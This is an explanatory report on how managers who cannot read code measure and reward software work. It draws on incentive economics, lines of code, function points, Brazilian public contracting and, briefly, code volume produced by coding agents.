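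A good number can greatly reduce the need for supervision. Ouchi worked with the parts division of a large company in which 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse for those items needed about 1,400 people, roughly 150 of them managers. The difference was partly because the buyers asked several manufacturers for quotes, so their supervisor could check most decisions by looking at the price. Competition between suppliers had already made that price very informative. An executive may find a count of deployments just as convenient, but no such process makes it informative.

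Replacing a non-technical manager with a technical one would therefore remove only some of the pressure to use simple metrics. The new manager could understand figures that her predecessor could not, and she could tell which ones to ignore, but she would still have a board to convince and too many teams to follow. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to compare managers who differ in technical knowledge but oversee similar numbers of teams and answer to similar people.

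### When the number is better than the manager

The alternative to numbers is often a manager's judgment, which can be worse. Managers have favorites, and they may trust a confident programmer over a quiet one. Even experienced reviewers sometimes disagree about the same code. Porter imagines a tax system in which experts decide what each citizen ought to pay. They might do a better job than the rules, but their decisions would vary from place to place, and people would soon suspect them of abusing their power. A programmer whose raise depends entirely on a manager's impression may suspect the same of the manager.

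*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) compares hiring managers' judgment with a test score. The study covers 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call center work. The firms gradually introduced an online test covering computer skills, personality, thinking ability and job scenarios. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could choose whomever they liked.

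The firms cared a lot about turnover, because the median worker left after only 99 days and training took up a good part of that time. Introducing the test increased workers' length of stay by about 25%. Managers often overrode it, for example by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. If they had done so only when they had useful information that wasn't reflected in the test results, their exceptions should have turned out well. But managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with stays 6% to 7% shorter for a one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's exception rate.

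Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over for someone with a lower rating, then hired in a later month. Green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants chosen ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants stayed only 4% longer than yellow applicants chosen ahead of them, a difference too uncertain to mean much. In the six firms with data on output per hour, the researchers found no evidence that managers were trading length of stay for higher productivity.

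The study wasn't an experiment, and the researchers could see who started work but not who had turned down an offer. Some apparent exceptions may therefore have been second choices, hired after a green applicant said no. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases where this was less likely, and many managers probably overestimated their own judgment.

The test resembles a software metric in some ways. A manager can read a green rating without understanding how the algorithm produced it, just as the shop's owner can read "40 tests passed" without understanding the tests. In both cases, someone with more detailed information can overrule the summary, and the firm can't easily tell whether she did so for a good reason or out of bias.

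But the jobs were very different from software development. Each person worked alone on essentially one task, and the firm could count the output. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's judgment may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks. They also point out that the hiring managers in their study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had less chance to learn from their mistakes than an engineering manager who works with her team every day.

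The two kinds of number also differ in purpose and in the evidence behind them. The hiring test predicts how someone will do in a job, while a software metric usually describes work a programmer has already done, knowing that the manager was counting it. The company that sold the test had compared earlier applicants' answers with their later performance to find which questions were useful. Before the shop's owner trusts a metric over her engineering manager's judgment, she would want similar evidence, such as a record showing that programmers who score well on it also write code that takes less work to change.

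## What happens when an incomplete measure is rewarded

Even a metric with such a record can fail once money depends on it, because people may look for easier ways to raise it. Sears used to pay its auto-repair mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorized. Mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs, California officials prepared to close the shops, and Sears abolished the plan in 1992. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, also cites the food company H.J. Heinz, where division managers got bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers delivered steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, at some cost to the company.

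Economists use the term distortion for a mismatch between what raises a measure and what raises the value it stands for. People game a measure when they exploit that mismatch, raising the measure in ways that don't raise the value, or even lower it. The management scholar Steven Kerr described many such cases in his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". He put much of the blame on a fascination with simple, quantifiable standards and on too much attention to the visible parts of a job. An evaluator who can't read code could easily make both mistakes.

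### When only one task counts

Performance pay makes people work harder, but when a job has several parts, it also directs their attention to the ones that are rewarded. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrated this with the debate over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and drill the basic skills on the test instead. Some teachers may also cheat. In 1989 a South Carolina school caught a teacher giving her students answers to the statewide test to improve her own rating.

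Suppose the shop's owner can count Tom's features but has no measure of maintainability, meaning how easy his code is to change. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to her of a little more effort on features and on maintainability. C₂₂ is how quickly maintainability work gets harder for Tom as he does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder it gets when he does more feature work. If Tom doesn't mind risk and does some maintainability work even without a bonus, the best reward for feature effort is

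B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and don't interfere with each other, C₁₂ is zero and the best reward is 1. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.8, the best reward drops to 0.2. At a ratio of 1, an extra hour on features makes further maintainability work as much harder as an extra hour on maintainability would, and the owner should pay no bonus at all, even if her feature count is perfectly accurate. If the two kinds of work help each other, the ratio is negative, and she should reward features more than their direct value suggests.

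Which case applies to software probably depends on the time span. The developers Fowler asked thought poor code slows a team down within weeks, so over a year Tom might deliver more features if he kept the code clean. But he has much less reason to keep it clean if he gets his bonus monthly or plans to leave in the spring.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used the same reasoning to explain why contracts for home remodeling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. They assumed that a contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and divide it however the homeowner wants. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, the contractor puts all his attention into speed. In their model the job is worthless if he gives no attention to unmeasured qualities, such as courtesy and care over details, so a fixed fee is best. This extreme result depends on extreme assumptions, but they point out that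 commercial buyers, who can specify and monitor quality better, do often pay for punctuality. Homeowners, like software clients, also often change the design midway, which would invalidate the deadline, and Holmstrom and Milgrom mention this as another possible explanation.

One remedy is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. The owner could pay Tom by the feature and put Clara on a salary to look after the code. But much of a feature's maintainability depends on how Tom writes it, so Clara might spend her days cleaning up his code.

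### The angle between measure and value

The economist George Baker developed a model that shows how much a distorted measure costs. Gibbons presents a simple version for a worker who is neutral toward risk. Tom chooses an amount of effort on features, a₁, and on maintainability, a₂. Together these form the vector a. The model has four parts:

- The value of his work to the owner is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, plus luck.
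- The measure is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, plus luck of its own.
- His effort costs him ½(a₁² + a₂²), or half the squared length of a.
- His pay is a fixed salary plus a bonus rate b times the measure.

Tom gains bg₁ from each unit of feature effort and bg₂ from each unit of maintainability effort, so he chooses a = bg. The surplus, which is the value of his work minus the cost of his effort, is then b(f·g) − ½b²|g|² on average. It is highest at

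b = (f·g)/|g|².

At that rate the surplus is ½|f|²cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. The salary only determines how the two of them share it. The owner gets the best possible result if f and g point in the same direction, and the measure is useless to her if they are at right angles. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, follow Baker in using this angle to measure distortion.

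Suppose features and maintainability are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1). A feature count doesn't measure maintainability, so g = (1, 0). Another measure might go up when Tom cuts corners, so g = (1, −0.5). Negative effort on maintainability means work that makes the code harder to change, such as pasting the price calculation into five places.

| Measure and bonus rate | Effort (a₁, a₂) | Score | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
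|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value, b = 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature count, b = 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Measure that rewards shortcuts, b = 0.4 | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Measure that rewards shortcuts, b = 1 | (1, −0.5) | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |

The first three rows use the best bonus rate for each measure. In the last row, the owner mistakes the measure for the value, treating f and g as the same, so a rate of 1 looks ideal to her. Tom's score of 1.25 then looks better to her than the 1 she would have seen with an honest feature count. His code is actually worth 0.5, and she has to pay him at least 0.625 to make up for his effort.

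His code still has some value in this example. But if g were (1, −1.5), shortcuts would raise the score so much that any bonus would make the software worse.

In this model, the expertise gap means that the owner doesn't know the angle. She can use her own records to find the length of g, by dividing Tom's average score, b|g|², by the bonus rate and taking the square root. But she can't work out g's direction from the scores. An experienced developer could make a reasonable guess by asking how she would raise the number if she were in a hurry.

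The owner does much better if she admits that she doesn't know which measure she has. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be the plain feature count or the one that rewards shortcuts. Her best single bonus rate is then two-thirds, which gives an average surplus of 0.25. If she knew which measure she had, she could average 0.3. If she confidently set the rate at 1, she would average only about 0.19. In this example, she loses slightly more surplus from overconfidence (about 0.06) than from ignorance (0.05).

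A high correlation between the measure and the value is not enough to justify a large bonus and can be misleading. Gibbons gives the example of a division's earnings and the company's stock price. Both rise and fall with the economy, but a manager who wants higher earnings this year may neglect the long-term work that would raise the stock price. Similarly, high-scoring programmers may write maintainable code only because talented people do well at everything, so the owner needs to know what Tom would do to raise his score.

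The angle alone determines the result here only because both kinds of effort are equally hard in the model. In *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, Schnedler (2008) found that the best measure also depends on how hard each task is for the worker, and leans toward the easier ones. The owner therefore also has to find out which parts of the job are hard, which someone who can't read code may not know.

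Early work on software metrics concentrated on other properties. Banker and Kemerer (1992), in *Performance Evaluation Metrics for Information Systems Development*, modeled a user who hires a developer but can't monitor him directly. Their criteria for a metric included precision (how little it varies for reasons outside the developer's control) and sensitivity (how strongly it responds to what he does). They used the model to explain why practitioners emphasize metrics that score fairly high on both.

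A count of finished features does well on these criteria. The cost of changing the code two years later does badly, because it also depends on which changes the business needs and who makes them. An informed manager might therefore reasonably prefer the count, but a precise and sensitive measure can still mislead. Banker and Kemerer thought evaluating software work requires several measures, because its success has several dimensions.

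### How a rising measure can make things worse

In Baker's model, Tom does nothing without a bonus, so the owner risks little by offering one. Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, added internal motivation, the wish to do good work for its own sake. His model has a customer, a manager and a worker who divides his effort between two tasks. For any total amount of effort, some split between the tasks is best for the customer. The manager can supervise in three ways.

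With no supervision, the evaluator measures nothing, and the worker does as much as his own motivation supports, in the mix of tasks the customer wants. With full supervision, she measures everything critical and gets more work in the right mix, though this can be very expensive. With partial supervision, she measures only some of what matters. The worker does more, but shifts his effort toward what she measures.

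As a rough illustration, suppose the value of Tom's code is his weekly hours on features multiplied by his weekly hours on maintainability, because features are worth little in code that nobody can change. Without a bonus, he spends 15 hours on each, for a value of 225. With a small bonus for features, he spends 20 hours on features and 14 on maintainability, and the value rises to 280. With a large bonus, he spends 36 and 4, and the value falls to 144. Compared with no bonus, he works ten more hours and his measured output more than doubles, but the code is worth about a third less.

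One of Austin's main examples is an employment agency that the sociologist Peter Blau studied. According to a 2008 blog summary with the same title as Austin's book, *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, the agency wanted to place people in jobs they would still have six months later. Employers had no interest in answering questions after they had filled a position, so management counted placements and compared them with the number of interviews. Interviewers then placed unqualified candidates and destroyed records of interviews that had not led to placements.

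Austin's main alternative to measurement is to delegate and rely on internal motivation, much like Ouchi's clan control. This requires employees to know what the customer wants. *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2018) therefore recommends that companies share what they know about customers with all their engineers instead of keeping it in a product department. The reviewer complains that Austin offers no compelling way to get more work out of people. Austin also sees limits to delegation, and he includes large software development among the cases in chapter twelve, *When Neither Management Method Seems Recommended*.

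### Measuring to reward and measuring to learn

Austin separates motivational measurement, which managers use to influence the people they measure, from informational measurement, which they use only to learn about the work. Informational measurement can help improve a process. The engineer Frederick Taylor, for example, found that men loading coal moved more in a day if they didn't lift their maximum each time. It can also help with coordination, as when a print shop tracks its paper supply to avoid running out.

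The owner can use the same number, how far behind schedule the refund form is, to decide whether to hire help, how to plan better next time, or whether Tom deserves a raise. Tom can't be sure which decision she is making, and she may later use the number for another. Unless he trusts her more than most people trust their managers, he will probably prepare for her to use it to decide on his raise.

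Advocates of measurement often compare a manager to a pilot reading cockpit instruments, as did several of the software experts Austin interviewed. Austin thinks the comparison would be more accurate if gremlins ran the plane's wing flaps and fuel flow, and controlled the instruments because they feared the pilot would replace them. Such a plane might occasionally hit a mountain while its instruments showed normal readings.

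Withholding bonuses doesn't fully solve this problem. Kaarbøe and Olsen note that teachers may teach to the test even when their pay doesn't depend on the results, because good scores make them look talented and may lead to a better salary later. A line count on a dashboard could influence Tom in the same way if he expects the next manager to look at it. The 2018 review concludes from Austin's argument that purely informational measurement of people doesn't exist. Austin is a little less absolute, since he allows for unusual trust and for a culture where judging people by measurements would be unthinkable.

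### Why people keep bad measures

Austin calls his first explanation earnest because the manager means well but wrongly believes she is measuring everything important. Experience may not correct this mistake. In the illustration above, a small bonus raised both the feature count and the value of the code, so the owner would have had good reason to try a larger one. The damage from the larger bonus might not show for months, and by then she could blame it on something else.

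In chapter eight, *Designing Incentive Systems*, Austin assumes that the manager knows what the customer wants, including the best mix of tasks. An owner who can't read code often lacks this knowledge, which makes the earnest mistake even easier to make. She may also stop thinking about the customer's needs. Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the goal. It differs from gaming, because someone who games a number knows it isn't the goal. Tom could surrogate too, if he came to believe that good code is just code that passes its tests.

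The cynical explanation is that managers know the measure is flawed. Austin observes that people who design measurement systems sometimes seem to continue even when they know the system is unlikely to work. A manager usually answers to someone above her, and improving numbers may help her career even if the software is getting worse. This fits Ouchi and Maguire's finding that managers measure results when they need evidence for others.

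Knowing more about software would mainly correct the honest mistake. Austin doesn't show which explanation is more common, and both could be true in the same company.

Austin also interviewed eight software measurement specialists with 15 to 30 years of experience in software, including Capers Jones, Lawrence Putnam and Tom DeMarco. He asked them 26 open-ended questions, according to chapter sixteen, *Interviews with Software Measurement Experts*. He chose software partly because interest in measurement was high there, although his model implied that software development is usually poorly suited to control by measurement.

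Most of the experts recommended informational uses, such as experiments to improve a process. But some expected the same system to also motivate people, and Austin found the "seeds of failure" in some of their advice. In the foreword they later wrote for the book, DeMarco and Timothy Lister admit that they had considered such failures rare and freakish until they read Austin's thesis.

Eight interviews can't show how often measurement goes wrong, and the interviewees were specialists in measurement, who may like it more than other developers do. Still, they all knew software very well, so understanding code apparently doesn't guarantee that someone will notice how a reward affects the people who write it.

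### When an imperfect measure is still worth having

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is too strong if taken literally in its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gibbons cites research on a company that installs car windshields, whose output rose after it switched from salaries to pay per windshield. People worked harder, and the new pay attracted workers who did well under it. Gibbons considers this an exception because few jobs are so narrow and easy to monitor.

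In software, a weak reward is safer than a strong one. The measure that rewarded shortcuts still produced a small surplus at a rate of 0.4. In Baker's model, half the best rate always yields three-quarters of the possible gain, while any rate above twice the best is worse than no bonus. An owner who isn't sure about the angle can therefore start with a low rate without losing much of the gain.

Professional pride can also make up for part of what a measure misses. Suppose Clara gets satisfaction worth 0.5 from each unit of effort on maintainability. Without a bonus, she would put 0.5 units into maintainability and none into features, for a surplus of 0.375, not counting her satisfaction. If the owner then pays a bonus on the feature count at a rate of 1, Clara also puts a full unit into features, and the surplus rises to 0.875, which is more than either the bonus or her pride would produce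 alone.

*The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) reports that when a company can measure one activity better than another, a manager who doesn't share the company's objective can help achieve it. By the same logic, a software company that rewards features might benefit from a programmer who cares about clean code more than the business requires.

Much depends on whether the bonus damages that pride, as Austin thinks external rewards often do. If it destroyed Clara's pride, the feature count would still yield 0.5, more than her pride alone. But the measure that rewards shortcuts would yield at most 0.1, and the owner would have been better off offering no bonus. The example also assumes that Clara's two tasks don't compete for her time, which makes the bonus look more effective than it would be if they did.

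A long working relationship allows for another kind of reward, a bonus based on someone's judgment of the work as a whole. No court could enforce a promise of such a bonus, so Clara has to believe the owner will keep it. In Gibbons's model, the owner will pay a bonus if it is no larger than the expected yearly profit from continuing the arrangement divided by the interest rate. If that profit is $3,000 and the interest rate is 10%, the arrangement is worth $30,000 to the owner, and a promise of $5,000 is believable. If there is an even chance each year that the owner will sell the shop and the arrangement will end, its value falls to $2,500, and she would gain by not paying the bonus.

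Judgment and measurement can support each other. The welding manufacturer Lincoln Electric pays workers by the piece, but about half of their pay is a bonus that depends on a supervisor's assessment of things like cooperation and dependability. The assessment can reduce the distortion from paying by the piece, and with the piece rate, less of the workers' pay depends on the company keeping its promise to pay the bonus.

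The simple version of this model requires both sides to see how good the work was. The shop's owner can't see this on the day Clara finishes a feature, but the owner could ask the engineering manager to judge it. The owner could also wait a year to decide on the bonus, by which time she will know how much trouble the next pricing change caused.

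## Measuring size: lines of code and function points

Many evaluators can't wait a year to see how much trouble the code causes. They may need a figure on the day of delivery, or even before the work starts, when they have to agree on a price with a contractor. They have traditionally used the size of the program. Most companies that measure size count lines of code, but some use function points, which are based on what the program does for its users.

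### How people count lines

A counting tool counts the lines in the source files, usually skipping blank lines and comments, which are notes for human readers. It can count physical lines, as they appear on the screen, or logical lines, which are complete instructions. A programmer can write the rule "if the code is valid, take off ten percent" on one line or spread it over five, and only the physical count will change. Someone also has to decide whether to include tests, code copied from other projects and code that another program generated. Two companies that both report a million lines may therefore have counted quite different things.

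Line counts became standard largely because project planners needed a size to start from, much as a builder starts from the floor area of a house. The best-known example is COCOMO, a cost model that the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. Its simplest version, for small teams doing familiar work, estimates the effort as

person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05.

A program of 10,000 lines should take about 27 person-months, and one of 20,000 lines about 56. The estimate slightly more than doubles because larger projects are harder to coordinate. The weakness is that nobody knows the number of lines until the code is written, and Clara and Tom showed how much that number can vary for the same feature.

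Line counts were also convenient for contracts because a buyer and a contractor could run the same tool on the same files and get the same count without having to judge the code.

### The cheaper program can score lower

*Cross-language productivity comparisons* (Sommerville, 2008) gives an example of how measuring productivity in lines of code can mislead. A programmer could write a control system in 5,000 lines of assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions, or in 1,500 lines of C, in which each line does more. Both versions need ten weeks of work such as analysis and design. Coding and testing take another 18 weeks in assembly but only ten in C. With four weeks to a month, the assembly programmer produces 714 lines a month and the C programmer 300, although the C version costs less and is ready eight weeks earlier.

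The assembly programmer looks better partly because he spreads the ten weeks of fixed work over more lines. But he would still look better if his manager counted only coding and testing time, with 278 lines a week against the C programmer's 150. A line of C takes longer to write and test because it does more.

In *Software Quality Metrics*, the consultant Capers Jones (2012) reports the same paradox on a larger scale, for versions of a telephone switching system in ten programming languages. The table includes four of the languages, which are enough to show the pattern. The totals in the second column are calculated from his other figures.

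| Language | Lines (approx.) | Staff-months | Lines per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 375,000 | 782 | 480 |
| C | 191,000 | 461 | 414 |
| C++ | 83,000 | 294 | 281 |
| Smalltalk | 32,000 | 195 | 162 |

The Smalltalk version took a quarter of the work and scored about a third as high. It seems unlikely that anyone built the same switch ten times under equal conditions, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but the direction of the difference matches Sommerville's example.

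Jones says the table comes from a consulting study at a telecommunications company. The developers knew that newer languages would save work and wanted to switch, but management resisted because the company's line counts made the old languages look more productive. This is close to a pure case of the problem this report is about.

Line counts can also make buggy programs look good. In another of Jones's examples, a program has 65 defects in 2,000 lines of C, while the same program in Java has 50 defects in 1,000 lines. The C version has more defects, but only 32.5 per thousand lines, compared with 50 for Java.

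Jones calls it "professional malpractice" to use lines of code for economic comparisons. He estimated in 2012 that coding made up only 25% of the cost of software. Finding and fixing bugs cost more, and the rest went to documents, meetings and management. He accepts line counts for narrower purposes, such as studying coding speed or how much of a program the tests cover.

### Counting what the user gets

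Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced function points in the late 1970s as an alternative to lines of code. A program's size in function points depends on what it does for its users, regardless of the programming language. The person counting works from the requirements, so she can make at least a rough estimate before anyone has written code.

She first draws a boundary around the application, to separate it from its users and from other systems. Then she lists every function that belongs to one of five types and rates it as simple, average or complex. The official manual has rules for these ratings, which mostly concern how many data fields and files a function involves. Hazan (2010), in *Como evitar armadilhas em contratos de fábricas de software*, gives the points for each type according to the 2009 edition:

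| Type | What it is | Simple | Average | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal logical file | Data that the application maintains | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| External interface file | Data that it uses but another application maintains | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| External input | Information that comes in, usually to change stored data | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| External output | Information that goes out after a calculation or similar processing | 4 | 5 | 7 |
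| External inquiry | Information that users simply look up | 3 | 4 | 6 |

For the shop's discount codes, a counter might find:

- a list of codes (simple internal file, 7 points)
- a list of loyal customers in a separate marketing system (simple interface file, 5)
- a form for creating codes (simple input, 3)
- the step where a customer applies a code to an order (average input, 4)
- a monthly report on the total discount per code (average output, 5)
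- a page for looking up when a code expires (simple inquiry, 3)

The total is 27 function points. At a price of $500 per point, the shop's owner would pay $13,500.

Clara's and Tom's versions would both score 27, because they do the same things for users. Tom no longer gains from copying his price calculation into five places, but Clara gets no credit for keeping hers in one. The count also doesn't reflect security or speed, except where the user's requirements include a separate function for them.

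Jones's telephone switch has 1,500 function points in every language, so the assembly team delivered 1.9 points per month and the Smalltalk team 7.7, which matches the real difference in cost. This is a weak test, though, because a manager can compare costs directly when two programs do exactly the same thing. She needs a measure of size when the programs differ, and then the comparison depends on whether the counts are reliable.

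### Whether two counters agree

In *Reliability of Function Points Measurement, A Field Experiment*, Kemerer (1993) had different people count the function points in the same business systems. Counts by two people who used the standard method typically differed by a little over a tenth. This is accurate enough for many purposes, since early estimates of software costs are often off by far more. It is a bigger problem in a contract that pays by the function point. On a system of 1,000 points at $500 each, a difference of a tenth is worth $50,000.

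Practitioners don't all apply function point analysis in the same way. In *Improving the reliability of function point measurement*, Kemerer and Porter (1992) surveyed practice at the time to find the sources of this variation. One remedy is to simplify the rules, but in *Improving Reproducibility whilst Maintaining Accuracy in Function Point Analysis*, de Freitas, Fantinato and colleagues argue that existing proposals simplify them too much and threaten accuracy.

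Honest people can count the function points in the same software differently, some higher and some lower. But a contractor paid by the point has a reason to settle every doubtful case upward, and a client who doesn't know the rules can't easily object. Function points are easy to read but hard to count, so a client who can't judge code may not be able to judge the count either.

### How Brazil's government pays for software

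Many institutions in Brazil's federal government have a small IT staff who manage and inspect contracts, while outside companies write the code, according to Rebello (2023), in *Análise dos modelos e contratos de desenvolvimento de software na administração direta*.

Public bodies often used to pay these companies by the hour. Hazan, who worked for the government's data-processing company, points out that this put the risk on the buyer. If the contractor assigned programmers who were still learning the language, the public body paid for the time they spent learning and might still end up without a working system. With a fixed price for the whole project, bidders who had to commit before the requirements were clear sometimes asked for too much to protect themselves. A price per function point divided the risk better, because the contractor paid for slow programmers and the government paid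 for any functions it added.

The government's auditors also wanted payments they could check. A technical note from the federal audit court, the TCU, advised public managers to pay for verifiable results, in quantitative units where possible. A 2008 federal rule allowed payment by the hour only with a justification and a link to specific deliverables. Lack of expertise was therefore only part of the reason for the unit. A ministry of skilled programmers would still have had to show the auditors what it had bought, much like the managers in Ouchi and Maguire's study who needed evidence that others would accept.

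In 2015 the court reviewed how federal bodies obtained their software. TCU's *Avaliação do modelo de contratação de desenvolvimento de software* summarizes the review, which drew partly on interviews with IT managers at ten organizations. These organizations had moved away from paying for staff positions and toward measures of results, especially function points. The auditors warned that very low prices could mean poor work, and recommended that buyers demand only the service levels they were able to inspect.

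A low price per point can lead to gaming. Hazan describes contractors who win a tender with a very low price and then try to introduce their own counting rules to raise the number of points. If the contract manager knows how to count and refuses, the contractor may leave only one person on the project and say that everyone else is busy with more profitable clients. Some buyers who didn't know how to count points left all the counting to the contractor. Others converted hours into points at a fixed rate, such as eight hours per point, which amounted to paying by the hour again.

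Most of Hazan's remedies require the buyer to know more or specify more. She recommends an office of trained function point counters, a minimum number of points delivered per month, and a penalty if the software has more than, say, 0.3 defects per point. She also suggests crediting the contractor for work discarded when the buyer changes its mind. If the requirements stage accounts for 20% of the work and a ministry revises a five-point report after that stage, the contractor gets one point for the abandoned version and five for the new one.

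Some public bodies used another unit, the technical service unit (UST), which they could apply to all kinds of tasks. The audit court objected to its use without standardization, and Rebello cites the court's concern about a high risk of overpricing. An auditor learns little from a buyer and a contractor agreeing that a task is worth 40 units if another ministry defines the unit differently.

Rebello studied 20 federal institutions in 2022. Half priced their contracts mainly by function points, often along with other units, and 45% paid for allocated staff, with payment linked to results. About 60% of the managers with function-point contracts wanted to replace them. None of the managers who paid for staff wanted a replacement, though some were undecided. The government seems to have been partly returning to paying for staff, a practice it had tried to abandon.

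There are several reasons not to blame all of this on the metric:

- Rebello started from the hypothesis that function-point contracts were in crisis, and he was himself the IT director of one of the ministries he studied.
- The managers' most serious complaints included inexperienced developers and contract prices too low to pay market salaries, which can cause trouble under any payment model.
- A manager at the agriculture ministry, which paid for staff, said that function points had made it clearer how long a piece of work should take.

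In 2023 the government kept function points but no longer relied on them alone. The Secretaria de Governo Digital's *Portaria SGD/MGI Nº 750, de 20 de março de 2023* (2023) allowed federal bodies to pay for development by function points, with hours for work that function points don't cover; by a fixed amount per sprint, a work cycle of up to four weeks; or by allocated staff, as long as payment depended on results. Even sprints had to produce results that the buyer could check with size metrics.

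Under the same rules, a public body with nobody trained in function points should consider hiring specialists, who may not work for the company that writes the software. It also may not pay them only by the number of points they count, since they would then benefit from a high count, as the contractor does. This seems sensible, but it gives the same short-staffed office a second contract to manage.

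### Complexity scores and the effect of size

Other metrics should in theory reflect quality more closely than size does. One of the most common is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a piece of code. For a simple function, this is the number of decisions plus one. If Clara's price calculation checks whether the code has expired, whether the item is on sale and whether the discount exceeds a maximum, it has three decisions and a complexity of four. A high score suggests that the code is hard to follow and needs many tests.

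But longer code usually contains more decisions and more places for bugs, so a complexity score might predict bugs simply because it rises with length. In 2001 Khaled El Emam and colleagues tested a group of design metrics on a large telecommunications system. At first the metrics were associated with bugs, as in earlier studies. Once the researchers accounted for the size of each piece of code, none of the metrics was still associated with bugs.

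Yossi Gil and Gal Lalouche found much the same in 2017 with 26 metrics. The more closely a metric followed size, the better it predicted things like bugs, and controlling for size tended to remove this ability. The software researcher Derek Jones writes that McCabe's metric does no better than a line count, but that "a fancy formula feels more sophisticated". The shop's owner couldn't interpret a complexity score of 14 anyway, so the line count would be the more honest choice for them.

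Controlling for size can also hide real problems. Tom's code is long because he copied the calculation five times. If researchers compared it only with other code of the same length, they would miss much of the harm he did. So complexity may still be harmful, even though the findings show that many metrics add little to a line count as predictors of bugs.

Size is useful for judging how much there is to read, test and maintain. If Tom's change is 900 lines and similar features usually take 200, the owner can ask the engineering manager why without understanding the code. A team that always uses the same language can also make rough estimates from its own records. These uses are fairly safe because nobody gets a raise for a bigger number.

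### Code volume since coding agents

When people wrote every line of code, the line count was at least loosely connected to effort. Coding agents have mostly broken that connection, but figures on code volume have become more prominent.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the lines of code each of its engineers merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and then started to climb. By the second quarter of 2026, the figure was eight times the 2024 level, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). But in a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated only about four times as much output. People can misjudge their own productivity, and the poll may have used a different baseline. Still, Anthropic's staff apparently didn't think their output had grown as much as their line count, and The Decoder (2026) called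 the real productivity gain unclear.

Anthropic reports that its AI model, Claude, also wrote a growing share of the code, from the low single digits before the company launched the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026.

Figures like these also reach investors, most of whom can judge code no better than the shop's owner but can easily understand an 80% share or an eightfold increase. The 80% share is good evidence that Anthropic's engineers rely heavily on the company's own product, which is relevant to potential investors. The eightfold increase is much weaker evidence of how much more the engineers accomplish, because it doesn't show how much of the new code was necessary or how long it will last.

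People who know software well also have trouble putting a monetary value on lines of code. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents and surveyed another 80. One interviewee described an organization whose AI-generated code had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. By Boehm's simple formula, 15 million lines would take about 58,000 person-months to write. The interviewee was sure the AI tool was doing something, but had "no way of taking lines of code and tying that to a pounds number".

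This is one person's account of one organization, and others may have better ways to measure value. But other interviewees described how extra code can become a burden. One said that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, so people have started to give up on reading them. He had also found the same thousand lines in two places, next to an old version that nobody had removed. An agent can apparently do what Tom did, only faster, and the copies would again count as progress if output were measured in lines.

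The interviewee with the 15 million lines still found the number useful as an early warning, but didn't want to manage anyone's performance by it. In the survey, 65.8% of respondents rated this approach as effective. Lyu and colleagues found that teams also looked at softer signs of value, such as earlier completion and lower staff turnover. The same interviewee had a "swimming-pool metric", which was whether employees had more time for things like the company pool.

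## Measuring activity: commits, story points and AI tokens

Programmers use tools that can count their activity automatically. The shop's owner could look up how many commits Tom made last month, how many of his pull requests the team merged, and how many tickets he closed. A ticket is an entry in a shared task list, such as a bug report or a feature request. Collecting these counts takes no training, and they are at least as easy to read as a line count.

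### What the counts record

Each count records an event, but not how much work went into it. Clara might make a single commit when she finishes the discount feature, while Tom makes 30 along the way. In *Assessing Developer Contribution with Repository Mining-Based Metrics*, Lima, Treude and colleagues report that a team leader at a Brazilian university's software department described this problem. Many commits for one bug fix may mean that the bug was hard, or that the developer likes to save small steps. A single commit could mean an easy fix or a habit of saving only at the end. The leader asked whether a high or a low number was supposed to be better.

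Pull requests and tickets are somewhat closer to finished work, because someone usually has to approve the change or close the task. But Tom could split one change into five pull requests, and a ticket can take ten minutes or three weeks. If Clara spends Tuesday helping a new colleague understand the checkout code, that work may not show up in any of the counts.

A rising count is also hard to interpret. *EngThrive* (2026) reports that when Microsoft made its developers work from home in early 2020, the average number of pull requests per developer rose by over 20% in the first two months, but 78% said they felt burned out. The extra pull requests may have been good, but a manager who watched only that number would have missed the burnout and thought her team was doing very well.

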